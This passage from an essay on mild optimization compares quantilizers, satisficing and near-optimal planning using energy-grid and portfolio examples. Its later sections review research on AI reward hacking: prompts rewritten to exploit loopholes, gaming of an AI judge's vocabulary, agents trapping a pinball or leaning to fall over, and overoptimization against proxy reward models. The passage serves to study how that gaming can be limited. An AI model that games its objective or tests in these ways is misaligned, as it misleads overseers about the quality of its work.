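An investor can avoid estimation errors by dividing the money equally among the available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 models that optimize the trade-off between expected return and variance, including extensions meant to reduce estimation error. They tested the portfolios on seven real datasets, using returns that were not used to fit the models. No model consistently beat the equal split on risk-adjusted return, value to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required. They concluded that estimation error more than offset the gain from optimal diversification.

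A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of its return. Suppose the best possible mix of n assets has a monthly Sharpe ratio of S, and an equal split has a ratio of S₀. The investor knows the variances and correlations but has to estimate the average returns from T months of data, and can keep some money in cash. On a common scale, the expected value of the optimized portfolio is S² − n/T, and that of the equal split is S₀². Optimizing therefore pays only if

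T > n / (S² − S₀²).

With 25 assets, S = 0.15 and S₀ = 0.12, the investor needs about 3,090 months of data, or 257 years. With ten years of data, the loss from estimation error is about 26 times the possible gain. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated around 3,000 months for 25 assets, using values typical of the US stock market.

The equal split has a large C by the optimizer's estimates, because the optimized portfolio looks much better on past returns. On fresh returns, most or all of that advantage disappears, and N can be positive. Gelmini (2024), introducing a replication of the study, calls the equal split a challenging benchmark for standard methods. The choice of data helps the equal split somewhat. DeMiguel and colleagues acknowledge that their assets are mostly portfolios of stocks, which are already diversified, so an investor loses less by splitting money equally among them than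 among individual stocks.

Weakened optimization can therefore recover what it gives up when estimates are poor, but poor estimates alone don't make quantilizing better than maximizing. Suppose the power company has 1,000 schedules whose true values have a standard deviation of 10, and its estimates carry noise with a standard deviation of 30. On average, only a tenth of a schedule's apparent advantage is then real. The highest estimate is about 102 points above the mean, and the top tenth averages about 55 above it, so a 0.1-quantilizer has a C of 47. The maximizer's true gain is 10.2 points and the quantilizer's is 5.5, so N is −4.7. The real loss is only a tenth of C, but the quantilizer still loses because schedules with higher estimates have higher true values on average when every estimate is equally noisy.

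The result changes if the errors are concentrated in a few options. Suppose 990 of the estimates have noise of 5 and the other 10, for schedules that rely on a new and poorly understood plant, have noise of 300. The maximizer almost always picks one of those 10 and gains about half a point. The quantilizer usually draws one of the well-understood schedules and gains about 15 points. A company that knew which estimates were bad could discount them and do better than either. Portfolio optimization is more like this second case, because the program places its largest bets on the assets whose past returns happened to overstate their prospects the most.

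The equal split is also a single fixed choice, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random. An investor who drew one portfolio at random from those of 1,000 other people might get one heavily invested in a few stocks. For a risk-averse investor, the average of those portfolios would be at least as good as a random draw, so the success of the equal split is weak evidence that random drawing would succeed.

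### Using the allowance to reduce fragility

Robust satisficing gives the planner another way to decide how cautious to be. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, have the planner name an acceptable target, a little worse than the best result that empirical optimization promises. The program then looks for the decision that would come closest to the target as conditions move away from the data. For a decision x with cost f(x, p) under conditions p, a forecast p₀ and a target cost τ, it solves

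min α, subject to f(x, p) ≤ τ + α d(p, p₀) for every p.

Here d measures the forecast error, and α is the decision's fragility, the most its cost can exceed the target τ per unit of that error. The planner chooses τ and doesn't need to choose an uncertainty set.

Suppose the target is $510,000 and the costs of the two grid schedules from the beginning rise evenly as demand climbs from 1,000 to 1,060 megawatts.

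| Schedule | Cost at 1,000 MW | Cost at 1,060 MW | Excess over target at 1,060 MW | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $500,000 | $530,000 | $20,000 | $333 per MW |
| One more plant | $508,000 | $515,000 | $5,000 | $83 per MW |

Robust satisficing selects the schedule with the extra plant because its fragility is a quarter of the other's. A plain satisficer with the same target would accept either schedule. It might also accept a third that cost $509,000 at the forecast demand and was as exposed to high demand as the cheapest, so the company would spend an extra $9,000 and gain no protection. The allowance limits C for both programs, but only robust satisficing uses it to improve N.

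Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on a portfolio problem and on distributing inventory across a network. They found that it improved results on new data by several measures, which they interpret as relief from the optimizer's curse. A follow-up, *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022), extends the method to decisions that rely on a regression forecast. It adds a second step that reduces the effect of errors in the regression coefficients while keeping the plan's fragility within the level already achieved, measured against a less ambitious target.

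However, robust satisficing may not find decisions that ordinary robust optimization would miss. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, when costs are convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain data and a few technical conditions hold, some robust satisficing solution is also a robust solution for an uncertainty set of some size. In their example of choosing a location for a delivery hub, accepting a cost 4 percent above the nominal optimum gave the same location as robust optimization with an uncertainty set of radius 0.1. Most planners would probably find a 4 percent increase in cost easier to think about than a radius of 0.1 in the space of probability distributions.

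The results of the purchasing tests were still sensitive to the target, which Kurtz and van Parys varied from 20 to 100 percent above the lowest estimated cost. Some problems also have no solution for any realistic target, because costs grow faster than linearly with the error, so no finite α is large enough.

The constraint protects only against errors that d can measure. For the power company, d is the gap between actual and forecast demand, so a schedule that cracks the turbine has the same fragility as one that doesn't if both cope equally well with high demand. To direct the allowance at unmodelled harm, a designer would need a measure of an action's risk that doesn't depend on knowing what the objective left out. The quantilizer uses the base distribution for this, treating an action as riskier the less often people take it.

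## What deliberate slack costs when the model is trusted

Planners often settle for a second-best option even when they trust their model. An energy ministry may want several affordable designs to choose from, and a grid operator has to publish tomorrow's schedule before a computer can find the cheapest one. These cases are the closest to satisficing with a correct objective, and researchers can measure C in them directly.

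### Flat optima

Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity a year. Wind farms on land supply it for 50 a unit and wind farms at sea for 51. Building everything on land is cheapest, at 5,000, but building everything at sea costs only 2 percent more, at 5,100, and any mixture costs something in between. This optimum is flat, meaning the planner can move a long way from it at little extra cost. If wind at sea cost 100 a unit, the optimum would be steep, and spending 2 percent more would move only 2 units out to sea.

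The price of robustness was low near a smooth peak because the first small step away from it lost almost nothing. Here each unit moved adds the same cost, and the total stays low because the two technologies are close substitutes. Small cost errors can then change which plan is best. For example, if onshore wind actually cost 51.50, the opposite plan would be best.

To map a flat optimum, researchers first solve the model for its minimum cost, c*. They then choose a slack ε and turn the cost into a constraint. For a linear model, *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) defines the near-optimal space as every design x that satisfies

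Ax ≤ b and cx ≤ (1 + ε)c*,

where Ax ≤ b stands for the model's original constraints, such as meeting demand in every hour. With the cost capped, the program can pursue a different goal, such as building as little wind power on land as possible, and then as much as possible. The two answers mark the ends of a range. Every total between them is also achievable, because a weighted average of two near-optimal designs satisfies the same constraints. Energy researchers call this method modelling to generate alternatives.

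*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) models a fully renewable European electricity system with 100 regions. The cheapest design costs €246 billion a year.

| Extra cost allowed | Euros per year | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 billion | About 200 gigawatts more or less onshore wind |
| 1% | 2.5 billion | A third less solar |
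| 4% | 9.8 billion | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | 18.5 billion | No offshore wind |
| 10% | 24.6 billion | No solar |

The planner can't have all of these at once. Even at 10 percent, the system needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind power of one kind or the other, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and new power lines. Costs also rise faster as the design moves further from the optimum. Removing the first third of the solar panels costs at most €2.5 billion a year, while removing the rest costs at least another €16 billion.

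The ranges in the table cover one technology at a time, so they don't show which combinations are possible. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) describes a fuller method, which traces the boundary of the near-optimal space and then samples designs from inside it. According to *ORACLE* (2025), computing time limits that method to about eight variables. *ORACLE* also compares a new method with existing ones on a large model of Switzerland's energy system and finds that the existing ones leave significant parts of the near-optimal space unexplored. Planners may therefore have more freedom than earlier studies suggested.

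### How much of the allowance a satisficer uses

The near-optimal space contains exactly the designs that a satisficer with the same threshold would accept. The threshold limits C, but the actual C depends on how the satisficer picks among those designs.

*Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps systems for importing fuels made with electricity. It allows 10 percent slack in cost and varies five capacities: solar, wind, electrolysers, batteries and hydrogen tanks. Suppose a satisficer picked a design uniformly at random from a five-dimensional space like that one, and cost rose in proportion to the distance from the cheapest design. Halving the slack would halve the width of the space in every direction, leaving 1/32 of the volume, so about 97 percent of the designs use more than half the slack. With d capacities, the average design uses d/(d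 + 1) of the slack, which for five capacities is 8.3 of the 10 percent. If cost instead rises with the square of the distance, the average is d/(d + 2), or 7.1 of the 10 percent. In a model with hundreds of independent capacities, a random pick would use nearly all of the slack in either case.

Energy researchers usually use the slack for a specific purpose. Neumann and Brown had their program build as few new power lines as possible, since the public often objects to them. *G-ORACLE* (2026) mentions a study that mapped the near-optimal space for each of several past weather years and looked for designs common to all of them. Those designs stay affordable if the weather of any of those years recurs. As with robust satisficing, someone had to specify the concern before the program could use the slack to address it.

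### Where grid operators stop

Grid operators accept slack every day because they run out of time. A test case modelled on PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, involves deciding whether each of 1,011 generators should be on or off in each of 24 hours, or 24,264 decisions in all. Operators now solve such problems by mixed-integer programming, a method for optimizing when some decisions are all-or-nothing.

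As it works, the solver tracks the cost of the best schedule found so far and a lower bound, which is a cost that no schedule can beat. It gets the lower bound by solving easier versions of the problem in which a generator may be partly on. The gap is the difference between the two, divided by the cost of the best schedule. If the best schedule costs $500,000 and the lower bound is $499,500, the gap is 0.1 percent. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) explains that users usually set a target gap above zero, which limits how far the answer can be from the optimum.

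MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses a target of 0.1 percent, according to *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018). Researchers often accept more. *Impedance-Based VSC Unit Commitment with STATCOM Support under High IBG Penetration* (2026), a scheduling study for grids with a lot of wind power, stops at 2 percent and reports that this doesn't change its main conclusions about which schedules are feasible.

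The reported gap is an upper bound on the loss, which may be much smaller. In *Power Estimation and Optimal Work-Charging Scheduling of Construction Electric Vehicles* (2026), the gap fell from 12.8 to 2.1 percent during a five-hour run while the best schedule stayed the same. That schedule was within about 2.1 percent of the optimum all along, and the solver needed the extra hours only to prove it. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) therefore reports the gap separately from the distance to the true optimum, and only that distance is C.

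### How a fraction of a percent adds up

Operators accepted larger losses when they scheduled generators by Lagrangian relaxation. This method sets a price for electricity in each hour, lets each generator respond to the prices separately, and then repairs the schedule so that supply meets demand. PJM began the move to mixed-integer programming in 2005 (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018, *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*). *Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024) credits the change with saving hundreds of millions of dollars a year in US markets.

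*Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) compared Lagrangian relaxation with mixed-integer programming on a day's offers from 276 generators in New England. The cheapest schedule cost $8.07 million. Eleven schedules from Lagrangian relaxation cost between 0.53 and 1.82 percent more, while the first schedule from mixed-integer programming cost $398 more.

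| Schedule | Extra cost per day | Over 365 similar days |
|---|---|---|
| New England, worst of the eleven | $146,500 | $53.5 million |
| New England, best of the eleven | $42,600 | $15.5 million |
| New England, first from mixed-integer programming | $398 | $145,000 |
| PJM test case, full 0.1 percent allowance | $29,500 | $10.8 million |
| PJM test case, first schedule found | $5,400 | $2.0 million |

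Sioshansi and colleagues used a textbook version of Lagrangian relaxation, and the operators' own software may have done better. The figures still show why operators work for improvements of tenths of a percent, and why a designer who proposed a C of 2 percent for a power grid would meet resistance.

The PJM figures come from Eldridge and colleagues, who solved their test case completely and then collected 100 schedules within 0.1 percent of the optimum. The most expensive cost $28,300 more than the optimum, but more than half were within $1,000 of it. The solver found 89 of the 100 by searching further after reaching the optimum, and Eldridge and colleagues warn that these may not be representative of all the schedules within the limit. A mild optimizer picking at random from all of those schedules could use much more of the allowance, as the random draws from the five-dimensional space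 did.

Flatness also seems to depend on the size of the system. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Sub-hourly Mechanical and Ramp Constraints* (2026) tests a shortcut that lets generators be partly on and then rounds each one to on or off. With 270 generators, the shortcut chose the same generators as a standard open-source solver, and the costs differed by less than the solvers' tolerance. On very small systems, the standard solver found cheaper schedules. A large grid has many similar generators, so a slightly wrong choice matters little. The power company with the 1,000-megawatt forecast had far fewer, and warming up one more plant added 1.6 percent to its costs.

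### Nearly equal costs, different winners

Individual generators can earn very different amounts under two schedules with almost the same total cost. In each of the eleven New England schedules, between 109 and 141 of the 276 generators earned a different amount from energy sales than they would have under the optimum. One plant that should have stayed off ran in several of the schedules and lost as much as $13,716 in a day. Another plant ran as it should have in most of the schedules but made a profit instead of a loss, because the schedules raised the price in one evening hour by more than $45 per megawatt-hour.

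The newer method didn't remove the problem. Before reaching the optimum, the solver found five schedules that each cost at most $398 more. The optimum treated two plants with identical offers the same way, but all five of these schedules treated them differently from each other. Most operators top up the earnings of plants that would otherwise run at a loss, and in this simplified problem the top-ups almost eliminated the differences.

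Generators' earnings still differed between schedules in the full New England problem, even with top-ups, and getting closer to the optimum didn't reliably reduce the differences. One schedule that was 0.13 percent from the optimum changed earnings by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour. The next four were closer, at 0.06 to 0.09 percent, but changed earnings by $0.17 to $0.20.

Consumers' bills varied even more in the PJM test case. Across the 100 schedules, total payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, although no schedule cost more than $28,300 extra to run. Payments varied this much because one price applies to all the electricity sold in an hour, and that price depends on which generators are running. At the peak of 93,800 megawatts, a price change of $1 per megawatt-hour moves $93,800 between consumers and generators.

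These are transfers, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Eldridge and colleagues also showed that a pricing rule that doesn't depend on the chosen schedule eliminates the spread in energy payments. But under the usual rule, a 0.1 percent limit on the stated objective puts no comparable limit on an outcome that the objective leaves out.

### Good rank and good value

A planner can also define slack by rank. Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili introduced this approach, called ordinal optimization, in 1992. It suits systems such as factories and communication networks, where engineers must test each design with a long, noisy simulation. Lee and Chew write that the engineer will "settle for the good enough alternatives with high probability" and give up on finding the best design with certainty.

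Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, define good enough as the top few percent of all designs. Each random draw misses the top fraction p with probability 1 − p, so the chance that N independent draws include at least one design from that fraction is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one of 1,000 draws lands in the top 0.5 percent is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or 99.3 percent. That chance is the same whether there are ten thousand designs or ten trillion. Reaching the top 0.0005 percent with the same confidence would take a million draws.

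The engineer then has to find the good design among the 1,000. Because the simulations are noisy, Lau and Ho recommend keeping a group of promising designs for closer study. Even 67 designs picked at random from the 1,000 have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of the best 67.

A highly ranked design may still be much worse than the best one. Suppose one design in 10,000 would save a company $100 million and no other design would save more than $10 million. A thousand draws will almost certainly include a design from the top 0.5 percent, but they have only a 9.5 percent chance of including the outstanding one. Without it, the company loses at least 90 percent of the possible savings. Lau and Ho accept this limitation, noting that a design in the top 1 percent of ten billion may still have 100 million designs better than it. Park and Choi (2001), in *Search Space Reduction in Ordinal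 Optimization for Performance Evaluation of DEDS*, call such a rank "no comfort at all" in a very large search space.

To see how good a design of a given rank is, Lau and Ho imagine sorting all the designs from best to worst and plotting their values. The top few percent are almost as good as the best design if the curve starts flat, but can be far worse if it starts steep. The uniform, normal and drug-search examples used earlier for quantilizers give three such curves.

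Park and Choi's test problem provides enough data to estimate how much performance a quantilizer gives up. They considered 6,561 settings of the service speeds in a network of queues, aiming to minimize the average time a customer spends in the network. For 196 settings this time was within 10 percent of the minimum, and for 550 it was within 20 percent. Suppose the base distribution gives every setting the same probability.

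| q | Settings in the pool | C, as extra time in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 196 | at most 10% |
| 0.05 | about 328 | between 4% and 14% |
| 0.1 | about 656 | at least 8.6% |

An experienced engineer wouldn't choose settings uniformly at random, so a quantilizer based on engineers' choices would probably do better. But even in this ordinary engineering problem, where good settings aren't extremely rare, the loss at a q of 0.1 is far above the tenth of a percent that MISO accepts.

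### Limits on loss and limits on harm

A planner who allows 2 percent of slack cannot, by construction, lose more than 2 percent under the model, so a low C in a study of this kind is no evidence that mild optimization would lose little. The studies do show how much the options vary within the limit. A quantilizer's loss has no such limit, because q fixes the share of ordinary actions it may choose from, not how good those actions are.

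A designer could let the quantilizer draw only from ordinary actions within 2 percent of the optimum. The protection would then depend on how often people get that close. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites a study of past decisions which found that the UK's energy system had deviated from the cost optimum by 9 to 24 percent. If that is typical, very few ordinary plans come within 2 percent, so Taylor's limit on harm would be very loose.

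The UK figures also give a rough idea of C for an energy planner that imitates people. A quantilizer with the same base distribution would lose less, since it draws from the better plans. The figures may overstate the loss, though, because past planners had goals other than low cost and couldn't foresee fuel prices.

Grid scheduling looks much more favourable. The eleven New England schedules from Lagrangian relaxation can serve as a small base distribution. Drawing from all eleven costs an average of 1.27 percent more than the optimum. Drawing from the cheapest three costs 0.60 percent more than the optimum, or about $48,400 a day, and the expected harm is at most 11/3 (about 3.7) times the average for the eleven. Eleven schedules from one algorithm can't represent everything operators might do, but C is low here because Lagrangian relaxation, the older method, was already close to the optimum,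 and that reason should apply more widely.

These studies don't measure how much slack improves safety, because the researchers scored every option with an objective they trusted. In the PJM test case, they also tracked energy payments, which were outside the objective. Payments varied widely among the 100 near-optimal schedules but averaged $53.0 million, close to the $53.2 million at the optimum. Hidden harms may follow a different pattern, because the search for a low cost can lead a program straight to them, as it did with the cracked turbine. Testing that requires an objective with a flaw that the researchers know about and the optimizer can exploit.

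## Experiments with AI systems that optimize a flawed objective

To measure how much restraint helps when an objective is flawed, researchers need to score everything an AI system does on both the flawed objective it optimizes and a better one it has no access to.

*SpecBench* (2026) provides both for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves. Each agent works from a specification, such as one for a SQL database, and can run visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine those features, as a real user would. Every model could pass the visible tests on every task, but the visible and hidden pass rates still differed. If the hidden tests stand for the true objective, that gap is E(m), the amount by which the stated objective overrates the maximizing choice. To get N as well, we need a cautious choice to compare with the maximizing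 one.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) made that comparison. In three settings with deliberate loopholes, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to earn more reward. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward on those questions only by giving that answer. The rewritten instructions described the loopholes quite openly. When another language model deleted those passages, the stated reward fell and the true reward rose, so C and N were both positive.

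Suppose the model in the hint setting would answer 80 percent of all questions correctly if it ignored the hints. Its average rewards would be roughly as follows.

| | Stated reward (U) | True reward (U*) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hints | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the hints | 0.4 | 0.8 |

C is 0.5, a large apparent loss that consists entirely of reward for wrong answers. When the objective is flawed, C includes any reward that came from the flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a production system. A rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. Going back to the old prompt would have a C of 56.9 points and, measured by precision, an N of zero.

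Deleting the bad instructions isn't mild optimization, because Biddulph and Carroll told the editing model which loophole to remove, and a mild optimizer has to work without that information.

### Searching less on problems with known answers

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to vary how hard an AI system optimizes. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model (a second model, usually trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. On maths and coding problems, researchers can also check whether that answer is correct.

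*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public dataset from 2024 with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as likely to be correct as an average answer. All six exceptions came from the coding task, and limiting n clearly helped in four of them.

| Reward model | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
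|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

With the last three reward models, a user would have done better to take one answer at random than to select at all.

Gui and colleagues also tested a gentler rule that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. Compared with best-of-32, it raised correctness by 0.68 points on average across all 65 combinations and by 9.16 points in the six bad ones, which implies an average drop of about 0.18 points in the other 59. This is close to a direct measurement of how much mild optimization lowers correctness when the objective is good enough and raises it when it isn't. The estimated gain is much larger than the estimated loss, but the average over all 65 combinations is uncertain enough that the overall gain could be zero.

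A team that has some correct answers to check against can avoid even the small loss. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to find the combinations where the top scores were misleading, capped n in those, and tested the result on the other half. This raised correctness by 0.85 points on average, with almost no loss elsewhere.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a larger n, up to 512, and a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained a network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its prediction error from the answer's score. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on three sets of problems.

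| | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty had an N of +9.6 points at n = 512 and did slightly better than stopping at the best n, which a user could find only by checking answers. On the other two sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. A reward model this weak makes restraint look better than it would with a good one.

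The penalty doesn't require a list of loopholes, because ordinary answers play the role of a quantilizer's base distribution. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. That answer also ignored the required format, which is easy to detect, so the penalty might still miss a harmful answer in the usual format.

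A method can also be too restrained. Yu and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the language model's own. Its results don't get worse as n grows, but it usually does no better than ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### A direct test of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers themselves in an older, much smaller experiment, giving the agents a misleading objective in each of three standard test environments.

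| Task | Stated objective | True objective | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Keep the car far to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Lean forward | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People played each game between 380 times (Video Pinball) and 3,835 times (Hopper). To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked these playthroughs by the stated objective, kept the top fraction q (from 0.5 down to 0.01), and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey also trained an imitator on all the playthroughs and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the stated objective. The agent failed in Mountain Car, but the same learning method did well there when Carey gave it the true objective, so the failure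 wasn't due to a lack of skill.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on the true objective in all three tasks, so N was positive each time. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. A designer who already had a good imitator would therefore have gained from quantilizing in only one of the three tasks.

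This result may be due more to the copying than to quantilization. With q at 0.01, the network had about 38 games to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise the stated score, the one effect it should reliably have. Yet that was the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything, since the hidden reward there could never be positive. Hopper had more games, and people who leaned further forward in it also tended to play better, so ranking by lean selected good games.

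### The rise and fall of the true reward

Researchers can vary the strength of optimization far more finely with language models. The best-known study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the study replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, the proxies, were trained on its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this pattern over-optimization.

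Gao and colleagues measure the strength of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized and original models, in units called nats. For best-of-n this has a simple formula. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below the winner. Selection makes a winner at level u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

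This is an upper limit if answers can tie. It is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With d as the square root of the divergence, the average gold score under best-of-n, measured from its starting level, closely follows

d(α − βd).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

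They attribute the two terms mainly to different errors. Independent, normally distributed noise makes the proxy overrate the chosen answer, as in the optimizer's curse, but can't make the gold score fall. They think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

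### Where a quantilizer would fall on the curve

A quantilizer makes each action in its pool 1/q times as likely, so its divergence from the base distribution is at most log(1/q). We can use this divergence to match a value of q with a value of n in best-of-n sampling. We can also match them by their limits on harm, since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely.

| q | Divergence in nats | n with the same divergence | n with the same limit on harm |
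|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | about 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | about 26 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | about 271 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | about 2,717 | 1,000 |

Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 1,000. The formula gives the gain at any other divergence as a share of the peak gain.

| Method | Divergence in nats | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.3 | 86% |
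| Best of 51 | 3.0 | 91% |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 100% |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 91% |
| Best of a million | 12.8 | 78% |

The curve is flat near its peak, as in the earlier examples of robust decisions, so stopping at half the best divergence loses only 9 percent of the gain. The 0.1-quantilizer does worse than a maximizer that searches 60,000 answers but better than one that searches a million, so the sign of N depends on how many answers the maximizer searches.

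These figures are rough, because Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, although its gold score peaked higher. They also found that a penalty on divergence worked like early stopping, ending the run sooner without improving the gold score at a given divergence.

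### Stopping early without seeing the true reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a geometric explanation that Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave for the peak. While an agent has room to improve in every direction, a flawed objective and the true one can rise together. Once the agent reaches the limit of what is possible, it can raise the flawed objective further only by trading one thing for another, which may lower the true one.

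For example, suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between clearing alarms and inspecting turbines. The stated objective gives 3 points for each hour of clearing alarms and 1 for each hour of inspection, while the true values are 1 and 2. The agent starts with no hours assigned and adds them in the direction that raises its stated score fastest, which is three hours on alarms for every hour of inspection. It reaches the 10-hour limit with 7.5 hours on alarms and 2.5 on inspection, for a stated score of 25 and a true score of 12.5. If the agent keeps optimizing, it moves all its time to alarms, which raises the stated score to 30 and lowers the true score to 10.

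Stopping when the time runs out has a C of 5 and an N of +2.5. Early stopping prevents the decline but can't correct the agent's direction, so it still forgoes a lot. Spending all 10 hours on inspection would have had a true score of 20.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. A team that can sample the true reward could therefore increase n until the true reward starts to fall, and stop there. Most teams can't sample it that freely, so they need another guide.

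Aouad and colleagues suggest using the amount of data the proxy was trained on. They updated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was excellent, although for the smallest proxy it was hardly better than a fit to log M.

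Their theory explains this slow growth. If the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base average is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If every answer were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the data limit by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). With less divergence the designer wastes information, and with more the designer risks over-optimization.

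For a quantilizer, this suggests a q of very roughly 1/(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, q would be about 0.003, which is much less cautious than 0.1. But in this theory, answers that nobody has compared are merely average. The rule therefore protects against not knowing which answers are good. It does not protect against a rare answer that does great harm.

Retraining a proxy on fresh data may not help for long either. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining during a run should delay over-optimization, assuming each round behaves like the first. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round, even though each update corrected it. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

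### What a gold model cannot measure

The gold score is itself a model's output. This matters in one of Gao and colleagues' examples, in which they asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A tornado, with a description | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with a description | 0.95 | 0.55 |

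Best-of-10 found the right answer, but a harder search replaced it with nonsense about a tornado. The gold model scored the nonsense lower than the right answer, although it then scored the pothole higher than the sponge. By the gold score, searching 30,000 answers was worthwhile, but most people would probably disagree.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture any difference between the labels and what people actually want. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may make the same errors. Using checked answers, like those in Gui and colleagues' data, avoids this problem but limits the experiments to questions with a right answer.

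Rare disasters are even harder to capture. Aouad and colleagues evaluated about a million answers, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. A kind of answer that appears once in ten million tries would probably be missing from that sample, however harmful it was. Marklund and colleagues say that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign. The measured N is then the benefit of avoiding poor answers, which may be a small part of the benefit quantilizers were meant to provide.

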